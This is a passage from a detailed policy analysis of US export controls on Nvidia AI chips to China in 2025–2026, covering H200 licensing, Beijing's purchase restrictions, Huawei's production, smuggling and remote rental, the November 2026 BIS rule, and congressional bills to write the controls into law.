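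These ratios probably exaggerate the effect because they compare legal imports with domestic production and leave out smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that two million chips were smuggled over 2024 and 2025, or a million a year. If smuggling had continued at that rate, and each smuggled chip had been as powerful as an H200, 890,000 legal H200s would still have raised China's new supply by about 64%, a very large increase from a single rule.

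In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data showing that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved nearly 880,000, or 26%. Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD were approved for everything they had requested. The documents did not show which chips these buyers had applied for, but the total approved is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap. The cap may therefore have limited approvals more than BIS's review of individual buyers did. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the H200 approvals. Chinese customers nevertheless received far fewer chips than BIS had licensed.

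### "In two years or three years"

The loosening stopped at the H200. Nvidia kept asking to sell Blackwell chips to China, and the administration never agreed. But in a Fox News interview from Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that "in two years or three years" he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China because American companies would "have something else" (The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). He called the H200 old and predicted that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year.

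That is a clear statement of the rolling standard, but with a longer delay than the H200's. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, and Trump allowed its sale to China 21 months later. Blackwell chips reached customers in 2025, so permission in late 2028 or 2029 would come at least three years after release. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so much of that period would fall under his successor. When reporters later asked whether China should have access to Blackwell, Trump said no, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп*.

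## Did China buy the chips, and did selling them slow Huawei?

Supporters of the sales predicted that Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia's chips as long as Washington allowed the sales. Washington licensed the H20 from August 2025 and in January 2026 opened the way for sales of the H200. Chinese companies wanted the H200 in very large numbers, but their own government held back most purchases.

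### The H20 orders that never came

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged back doors in the chip. A back door is a hidden feature that would let an outsider track, control or disable the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The accusation was easier to believe because American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to report their location.

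Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and sales had effectively stopped by around August, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Nvidia had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter ending July 27 because of the American license requirement. The next quarter is a better test of whether China would buy the chips, because Nvidia had licenses by then. It had hoped to ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter but sold about $50 million. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress said sizable orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

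In September the regulator went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands. Euro2day's *Απαγόρευσε η Κίνα τη χρήση τσιπ τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της Nvidia*, a Greek version of a Financial Times story, adds that the instruction came after Chinese regulators concluded that domestic chips now performed about as well as Nvidia's chips for China.

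The regulators' position was reasonable on specifications alone, because Huawei's Ascend 910C was much faster at arithmetic than the H20 and had only about a fifth less memory bandwidth. But far too few 910Cs were available, and Huawei's software was much less mature than Nvidia's.

### From two million H200s to a few

The H200 was harder to refuse because no Chinese chip matched it for training. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Chinese officials held emergency meetings in December 2025 and considered making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio with H200s. Nvidia planned a first delivery of 40,000 to 80,000 H200s.

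China's rules on buying H200s changed almost weekly in January. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes a temporary freeze on purchases, followed by an instruction to buy only when "necessary", for example for university research. Officials did not define "necessary". In the week the American rule took effect, Chinese customs told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and one source told Reuters it was "basically a ban for now". By then Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion.

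Later that month Beijing reportedly agreed to let in several hundred thousand chips, with the first going to three internet companies. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, most of them for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the buyers had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States, a route Washington required so that it could collect its 25%.

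In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training but should favor Chinese processors for inference. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

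Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA's November 2026 article *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The article cites two people who said that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. Hardly any had arrived by mid-July, so that stockpile must have built up in about four months.

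| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for H200s, reported in December 2025 | more than 2 million |
| Nvidia and AMD chips licensed by BIS | nearly 880,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s Beijing was expected to approve, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s each of several large companies had received | about 10,000 |

Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, enough to buy 89,000 to 120,000 H200s at $20,000 to $27,000 each. The 600,000 chips said to be in Hong Kong would be worth $12 billion to $16 billion at the same prices, five to seven times the reported sales. Either most of those chips still belonged to Nvidia or a distributor, many arrived after the quarter ended, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

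On November 17 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after the board removed Huang the week before, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to chips the day before, and that Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. The Hong Kong stockpile would have been a sufficient commercial reason to stop shipping. Nvidia also gave up little revenue, since the China sales were about 2% of the quarter's total of $115.8 billion, according to Financial Express' summary of the results.

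### How many chips Huawei made

Huawei does not publish its output, and estimates for 2025 vary. Among those McGuire collected at the end of that year, the Commerce Department had said in June that China would make 200,000 AI chips, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete 200,000 to 300,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, twice the number for 2025, according to a summary in MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*.

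Epoch AI later arrived at much higher numbers for both years.

| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's sources (910C only) | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI (all Ascend chips) | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 equals McGuire's deliberately extreme case, which he set at double the highest public figure. Some of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and the public figures exists because they count different things. Epoch AI includes the older and weaker 910B, and some reports count dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip. A 910C contains two dies, so Huawei's reported plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 means at most 800,000 such chips. Epoch AI also has no independent count for past years and combines the estimates of outside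 analysts, according to the notes on its chip sales data. Still, most observers in 2025 had probably guessed too low.

The higher count does not bring Huawei close to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips of 2026 match the arithmetic performance of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, equivalent to 23 million. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. That would put the total for all Chinese chipmakers at about 1.1 million H100s.

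### Memory and yield

The supply of processor dies was apparently not Huawei's main constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. TSMC had also made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls.

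The shortage was in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, the stacks of memory that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, and built its estimate for the year from the memory Huawei could find:

- 750,000 chips with a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, which suits them mainly to reading prompts
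- 430,000 chips of the older 910C type, with foreign memory from the stockpile or from smugglers
- 240,000 chips with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled HBM

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These are estimates, and the smuggling figures are especially speculative, but the 1.5 million total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

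Yield, the share of dies that work, was the other limit. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to catch one. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, the yield for a die of area A is:

yield = 0.70^(A ÷ 137)

An 800-square-millimeter die, about the size of Nvidia's Hopper processor, would have a yield of 12%. Huawei used two dies of about 665 square millimeters in the 910C and reduced the die size to about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950. By this formula, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. SMIC's real yields are not public, but the trade-off between die size and yield helps explain why Huawei's 2026 chip does less arithmetic than its 2025 chip.

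### Could more sales have slowed Huawei?

US chip sales to China could hardly have slowed Huawei in 2026, because Huawei was already selling everything it could make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent that would lift Huawei's AI chip revenue from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion. The price of its new chip had risen by about 20%. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reported that Huawei conceded at its own conference in September that supply was short.

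If Huawei has more orders than it can fill, losing some of them to Nvidia doesn't reduce its sales. Suppose it can make 1.5 million chips and has orders for 2 million. Nvidia could take 500,000 of those orders before Huawei sold fewer chips, and the whole Hong Kong stockpile would not go far past that point if each H200 replaced one Ascend. Each would probably replace two or more, since an H200 is about twice as powerful, so a very large import program could have hurt Huawei. The damage from the restrictions was limited for a similar reason, because the extra orders they sent to Huawei could not give it memory that it didn't have.

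Orders matter more over several years, because higher prices pay for new factories and customers who have to use Ascend chips find the faults in Huawei's software. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues for these reasons that the US should sell China capable chips, but not the best ones. The strongest evidence for this view is DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026. DeepSeek adapted it to run on Ascend chips and gave early access to Huawei, but not to Nvidia or AMD. However, the adaptation covered inference. V4's weights suggest that it was trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and when DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

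Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says the company estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huang has put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, down from the 50% he cited in May 2025. The US restriction of April 2025 had already stopped H20 sales to China, and sales stayed close to zero after Washington agreed to license the chip again because Beijing discouraged purchases. Xu also said that Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports because it could not meet demand at home, so the spread of Chinese chips abroad that Bessent fears is not a near-term problem.

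Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. In October 2026 The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a workstation card that complied with the export rules. The companies planned to use the cards mainly for inference, for which Beijing preferred Chinese chips. Nvidia warned that customers might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so demand was probably lower than 3 million, but it was clearly large. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* adds that the same buyers had earlier shown little interest in weakened chips, which they thought too expensive for their performance.

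Huang was right that Chinese engineers preferred Nvidia's products, but their preference didn't decide whether China bought the chips. The engineers still preferred them after more than a year of getting very few.

### Three readings of Beijing's refusal

The first reading is that the dependence strategy could never have worked, because China's leaders would not accept dependence on American chips. Allen dates their turn toward self-reliance to the ZTE cutoff of 2018. In May of that year, Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said the case showed that his company could not compete without chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. But Beijing let companies buy about a million H20s in 2024 and order $16 billion more in early 2025, which counts against this reading. It may have opposed lasting dependence and still tolerated large purchases.

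The second reading is that Beijing turned against the chips because of the April 2025 restriction, which stopped the supply overnight. This fits the timing, since Beijing's open opposition came just afterward. An executive at one of the Chinese companies told the Financial Times in September 2025 that people had earlier hoped for new Nvidia supplies if relations improved, but that everyone was now working on the domestic system. Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" probably added to the opposition. But the regulator also blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, which Washington had not restricted, and Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that officials were already discouraging purchases of the H20, so the April decision probably hardened an existing policy.

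On the third reading, Beijing uses American chips only to fill gaps that Chinese chipmakers can't. This reading fits the H200 record best. Officials allowed limited numbers for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserved inference for Chinese chips. They also considered tying each H200 to a purchase of domestic chips. They never defined "necessary", which let them adjust the flow. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers also filled part of the gap, which made it easier to refuse legal imports.

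By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, while 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong. If the Chinese government had only wanted to fill the gap, it would presumably have let more of them in.

In December 2025, McGuire offered another explanation, that the refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get stronger chips, because China was too short of computing power to turn any away. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing refused most of those too. McGuire can be right only if Beijing was holding out for Blackwell, and there is no public evidence that it was. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took the opposite view, that the September 2025 ban was a sign of confidence in Chinese chips. The price of H200 servers a year later suggests that this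 confidence was premature.

Apart from the summons of Nvidia, nearly everything known about Beijing's instructions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Internal guidance from before April 2025 would be the best evidence for choosing between the first two readings. It could show whether officials were already planning to phase out Nvidia on a fixed schedule, in which case the American restriction changed little, or expected to keep buying, in which case it may have changed a great deal.

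Outsiders can test the third reading. China's stock of foreign memory should be nearly gone by early 2027, and the new American rule should make it harder to rent chips abroad. If Beijing is filling gaps, it should then release the H200s in Hong Kong, and cut approvals again once Chinese memory makers catch up. If it leaves the chips there through a worsening shortage, the first reading becomes much more plausible. Under the second reading, Chinese buyers would return after a long period of reliable American supply, which is nearly impossible to test while Washington keeps changing its rules.

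### Why the effects were smaller than forecast

Both sides had expected licensed sales to be much larger. In McGuire's scenario, 3 million H200s would go to China in 2026, and CNAS had calculated that the January rule allowed the equivalent of 890,000. Huang had spoken of a $50 billion market. In the one quarter with significant deliveries, licensed sales came to $2.4 billion, or perhaps 100,000 chips.

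The opponents had mostly estimated how many chips the rule would allow, while the supporters had estimated Chinese companies' demand. Once Beijing restricted purchases, neither amount was the limit on sales. American conditions also slowed sales. In May, Nvidia had buyers with approval but had made no deliveries, and routing the chips through the United States added a duty and raised a security objection.

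Forecasts of Chinese production were also too low. CNAS had estimated that the permitted imports would be 2.3 times China's own output in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that those imports would have been about equal to Huawei's output alone.

The H200 sales could still have a large effect later. The chips in Hong Kong together have about two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have already been through US licensing, and whether they reach the mainland now depends mainly on Beijing.

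## Why did the controls tighten again in late 2026, and can Congress fix them in law?

While Beijing held up H200 shipments in Hong Kong, Chinese developers were already using stronger American chips that Nvidia could not legally sell them. Some rented time on chips in other countries' data centers, which appeared to be legal. Others used chips smuggled into China. In November 2026 the US government acted against both practices, and in early December congressional leaders agreed to put parts of the chip controls into law.

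### Renting and smuggling

BIS's 2023 rule covered chips shipped to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether that included chips the entity would only rent. BIS had also advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Blackwell chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in Beijing. National Law Review (2026) links this business to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly becoming some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

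Nobody appears to have published a total for rented chips. The best indication is the CSIS forecast from early 2025 that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100:

628,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 450,000 H100s

That is a forecast for one company in one country, and some of the capacity would go to ordinary servers. But even a fifth of that capacity would be about nine times the 10,000 H200s that each of several large Chinese companies had legally imported by November 2026.

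Epoch AI's estimate that about two million advanced chips were diverted over 2024 and 2025 is still the best figure available. Estimates of hidden trade are always uncertain, but on December 1, 2026, Huang conceded under oath that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

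Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, is the case that has drawn the most attention. US authorities have been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing. Nvidia decided in October 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told lawmakers he may not have told Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about this decision. Some of those customers may have kept selling equipment containing Nvidia chips to Megaspeed.

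### The rule of November 16, 2026

BIS released its remote access rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The main control applies worldwide. A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. It takes 758 H100s or H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed that limit, or 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or 223 of its B300s.

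This is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a license. It is also far too little to train a leading model. Repeating the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 on 757 H100s would take about five months. Reaching 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights, would take more than four years on the same chips, even at peak speed.

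The limit is weaker against inference, because a developer needs its chips close together for training but can answer users' requests from many separate places. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share workloads as a single system, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one training cluster between two buildings. It is less clear whether BIS would count 20 small sites together if each answers requests for the same app.

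The rule also requires a chip seller to collect evidence that the data center has checked its own customers, including who owns them. If the data center won't provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The rule has two gaps. It covers exports and foreign data centers, so as written, a Chinese company can still rent chips located in the United States. BIS also exempted data centers that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank social media posts, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

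A second control deals with diversion. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. They don't need one if the buyer's ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor's suppliers have to apply for licenses. The American company is still subject to the 12 million limit if it rents to Chinese customers, because BIS made no exception for American operators. A third set of changes makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made at foreign factories.

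Data centers that already serve Chinese customers on a "significant" scale have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Counting from November 19, that period ends on February 17, 2027. BIS did not define "significant", though it seems to have meant the 12 million threshold. It will review applications case by case and could refuse or approve nearly all of them without changing the rule, so how strict the rule is will not be clear until BIS starts deciding.

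### Does BIS have the power to do this?

Requiring a license to ship chips to a data center is ordinary export control. The legal difficulty arises when a foreign company that bought its chips lawfully later takes on a Chinese customer, because no chips are shipped. BIS treats the new use as an "in-country transfer", which needs a license. This has a real basis in the export regulations, which define such a transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country.

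The best argument against BIS's authority to issue the new rule is its earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology and that has not become law. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. WilmerHale concludes that BIS may lack the power to impose every part of the new rule.

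BIS also maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. It considers a chip to be "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of the data center's computing power, even remotely. If a Chinese customer used 6,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center, for example, BIS would now regard the original sale as a violation. If the customer used 4,000, the sale would have been legal at the time, and only the new rule would apply.

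The argument is reasonable for a data center that exists to serve one Chinese company. But in the same 2023 rule, BIS asked for public comments on companies that rent out computing power, which would have been odd if it had already restricted many of them. BIS now wants companies that violated its interpretation to report themselves.

A court may not settle the question soon, for much the same reasons that nobody has challenged the 25% charge on the H200. However, a foreign data center operator facing a penalty would have a stronger incentive to sue.

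### The Nvidia scandal

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive around November 12, though some reports say he was ousted. News organizations had reported that he had an affair with Alice Huang, a former top executive at Megaspeed whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. China denies that she is a spy, and Reuters could not reach her. Jensen Huang told Congress in writing that he never believed she was one and that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Nobody has published evidence that the reported relationship influenced a US licensing decision.

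He was back after 11 days. *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, reports that Trump intervened after Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value.

BIS released its rule only a few days after the resignation, but had been preparing it for much longer, and lawyers described it as long-awaited. Officials had first raised remote access in 2023. The main bills were also older than the scandal. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 in response to the H200 decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). By July 2026 his committee had approved versions of the three bills that leaders later accepted, and Senate leaders planned to put all three in their defense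 bill. Beijing was already objecting that month (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington to press Trump on chip controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

The scandal probably changed who could stop these proposals. BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual public statement for an agency. Bessent had defended selling the H20 in 2025, but US officials told the Journal that he and Rubio were trying to restrict chip sales by the time of the H200 decision. The two men thought Trump agreed with them, but Huang called Trump and recommended the sales, and the White House dropped their plans. These accounts come from unnamed officials on the losing side,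 but they are consistent with what happened with the H20.

Huang was out of office when the rule came out in November 2026. Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for failing to crack down on Megaspeed, and the department has since put the company on a trade blacklist. Without the scandal, the rule might well have come out anyway, but its opponents would have had a much better chance of delaying it.

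### Why Congress failed in 2025

Lawmakers who want a vote on chip rules or licenses usually try to attach their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century and presidents rarely want to veto it.

Members of Congress tried to write the controls into law in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have stopped chipmakers from putting buyers in China and other countries of concern ahead of American customers. It also called for a policy of denying export licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that.

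In October 2025, the Senate passed its defense bill with the act included, but the House and Senate dropped the act when they negotiated a single text. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with the White House's support. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million to fight his bill. The lobbying did succeed, but that figure seems too high, since Nvidia reported spending $4.9 million on all its lobbying in 2025.

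The January 2026 rule on the H200 kept part of the GAIN AI Act by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. But BIS wrote that condition, so it can also remove it.

### What changed in 2026

Congressional leaders approved three chip bills for the 2026 defense bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to agree, on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little in the negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed.

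| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers first | dropped from the 2025 defense bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | no Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; reports to Congress on weaker chips | approved for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | approved for the defense bill |
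| MATCH Act | pressure on allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | approved for the defense bill, softer on repairs |
| Remote Access Security Act | clear authority over rented computing power | not one of the three; the AI Overwatch Act has some language on the subject |

Three differences from 2025 probably mattered. The hearings made it politically harder for Republicans to side with Nvidia. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterms, so Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms themselves before January. The new main bill was easier for Trump to accept because it would forbid sales he had already refused. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, presented the bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy". The White House has signaled it will support some of the measures.

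In early December, the final text of the defense bill was not yet public, and its passage was not certain. The House had passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Lawmakers were also fighting over the war with Iran and military cooperation with Israel. Warren, one of the strongest supporters of the chip bills, was among 12 senators who wanted leaders to remove the provisions on Israel (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing (Marketplace, 2026, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*).

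### What the AI Overwatch Act would forbid

The most detailed public version is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced in April. The defense bill will differ from it, but the April text shows how its sponsors tried to close gaps in earlier rules.

It would ban sales to China of any data center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same limit BIS chose in January. For chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, the ban would start at the 2023 thresholds, including a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H200 under license but could not design a new chip with a TPP of 20,000 for China, which would end the series of chips made for that market that ran from the A800 to the H20.

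Weaker chips would need a license, and Congress would have to receive a report at least 30 days before BIS approved it. This group includes any data center chip that moves 1,400 gigabytes a second or more to and from memory. That would cover the H20 and put into law the kind of numerical threshold that the government's April 2025 letter about the chip lacked.

BIS would also have to certify that the government has "no information" that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance work. That would be hard to certify honestly for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or BYD, which have all received licenses and are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have Chinese military backing.

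Lawmakers had other reasons to want oversight of licensing. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's testimony, the Commerce Department shared its planned conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments and passed their comments to US officials. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with license applicants. It is not known whether the department accepted any suggested changes.

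The April text has a large exception for products that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". On a plain reading, the bill would not cover the RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered by the million in October 2026, unless officials could show that Nvidia marketed them for data centers.

### Tracking chips and restricting equipment

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported chips are. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected diversion. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use its software, which can report a processor's location for US audits. That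 considerably weakens the feasibility argument, although software that cooperative customers install is easier to build than a tracker that smugglers can't disable. Chinese officials already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain back doors, so the act would give them another reason to refuse legal imports.

The MATCH Act would affect Huawei most directly. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies ASML and Tokyo Electron make essential chipmaking equipment. The officials would then have to apply US controls directly to those companies' sales. An earlier version would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for US permission. European leaders have urged the United States not to go ahead with the act. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from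 China.

The equipment restrictions also partly address Huang's argument that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market, because they would make it harder for Huawei to expand production to supply that market.

### How hard would the law be to undo?

The ban on Blackwell-class sales would be temporary. *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted in July, reported that negotiators had cut it from two years to 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the ban would expire around the end of June 2028, before late 2028, the earliest date he has suggested for allowing such sales himself. Until then, it would stop him from changing his mind, as he did within three months over the H20, and from offering Blackwells to Xi in trade talks.

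Presidential waivers are a common weakness in laws of this kind. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version Mast proposed in June, has no waiver for the strongest chips. For weaker ones, the certifications work partly like a waiver, because the officials who want to approve a sale are the ones who certify that it is safe. Mast's version would let Congress block a license only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the system Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The comparison is not very encouraging for supporters, because Trump vetoed the resolutions Congress passed in 2019 against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

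The April text makes the thresholds harder to change. BIS would have to wait until 24 months after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race before adjusting them. Even then, a majority of an interagency committee would have to agree, and officials would have to consult Congress 30 days in advance. BIS needed no such approval when it raised its threshold for China in January 2026.

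A president can also leave a law unenforced, as Trump did with the law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, and Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. Doing the same for Blackwell chips would be riskier for Nvidia, which would have to ship billions of dollars of chips without a valid license and rely on a promise that the next president could withdraw. Weak enforcement of the other provisions is more likely, because BIS would have to check location reports and data center customers around the world, and both parties think it has too few experts.

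Congress could also remove the restrictions later. The defense bill comes back every year, so opponents could repeal them the same way supporters hope to add them, through private negotiations over a bill that lawmakers feel they have to pass. Repeal looks unlikely while Democrats control both chambers and many Republicans want tighter controls, but an extension in 2028 would need its own majority. By then, China may still have considerable leverage over rare earth magnets, which helped it win the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in 2025.

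## Which limits held, and do the lessons carry over to limits on AI itself?

The longest-lasting limit in the American effort to hold back Chinese chipmaking covers the machines that make the best chips, rather than the chips themselves. It does not depend on an act of Congress, though supporters of the chip bills expect a statute to last longer than a rule that BIS can rewrite.

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the previous generation, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. SMIC ordered one in April 2018, according to a report that Allen cited in his Senate testimony. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and the Dutch let ASML's export license lapse in 2019. No public record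 shows ASML delivering an EUV machine to China.

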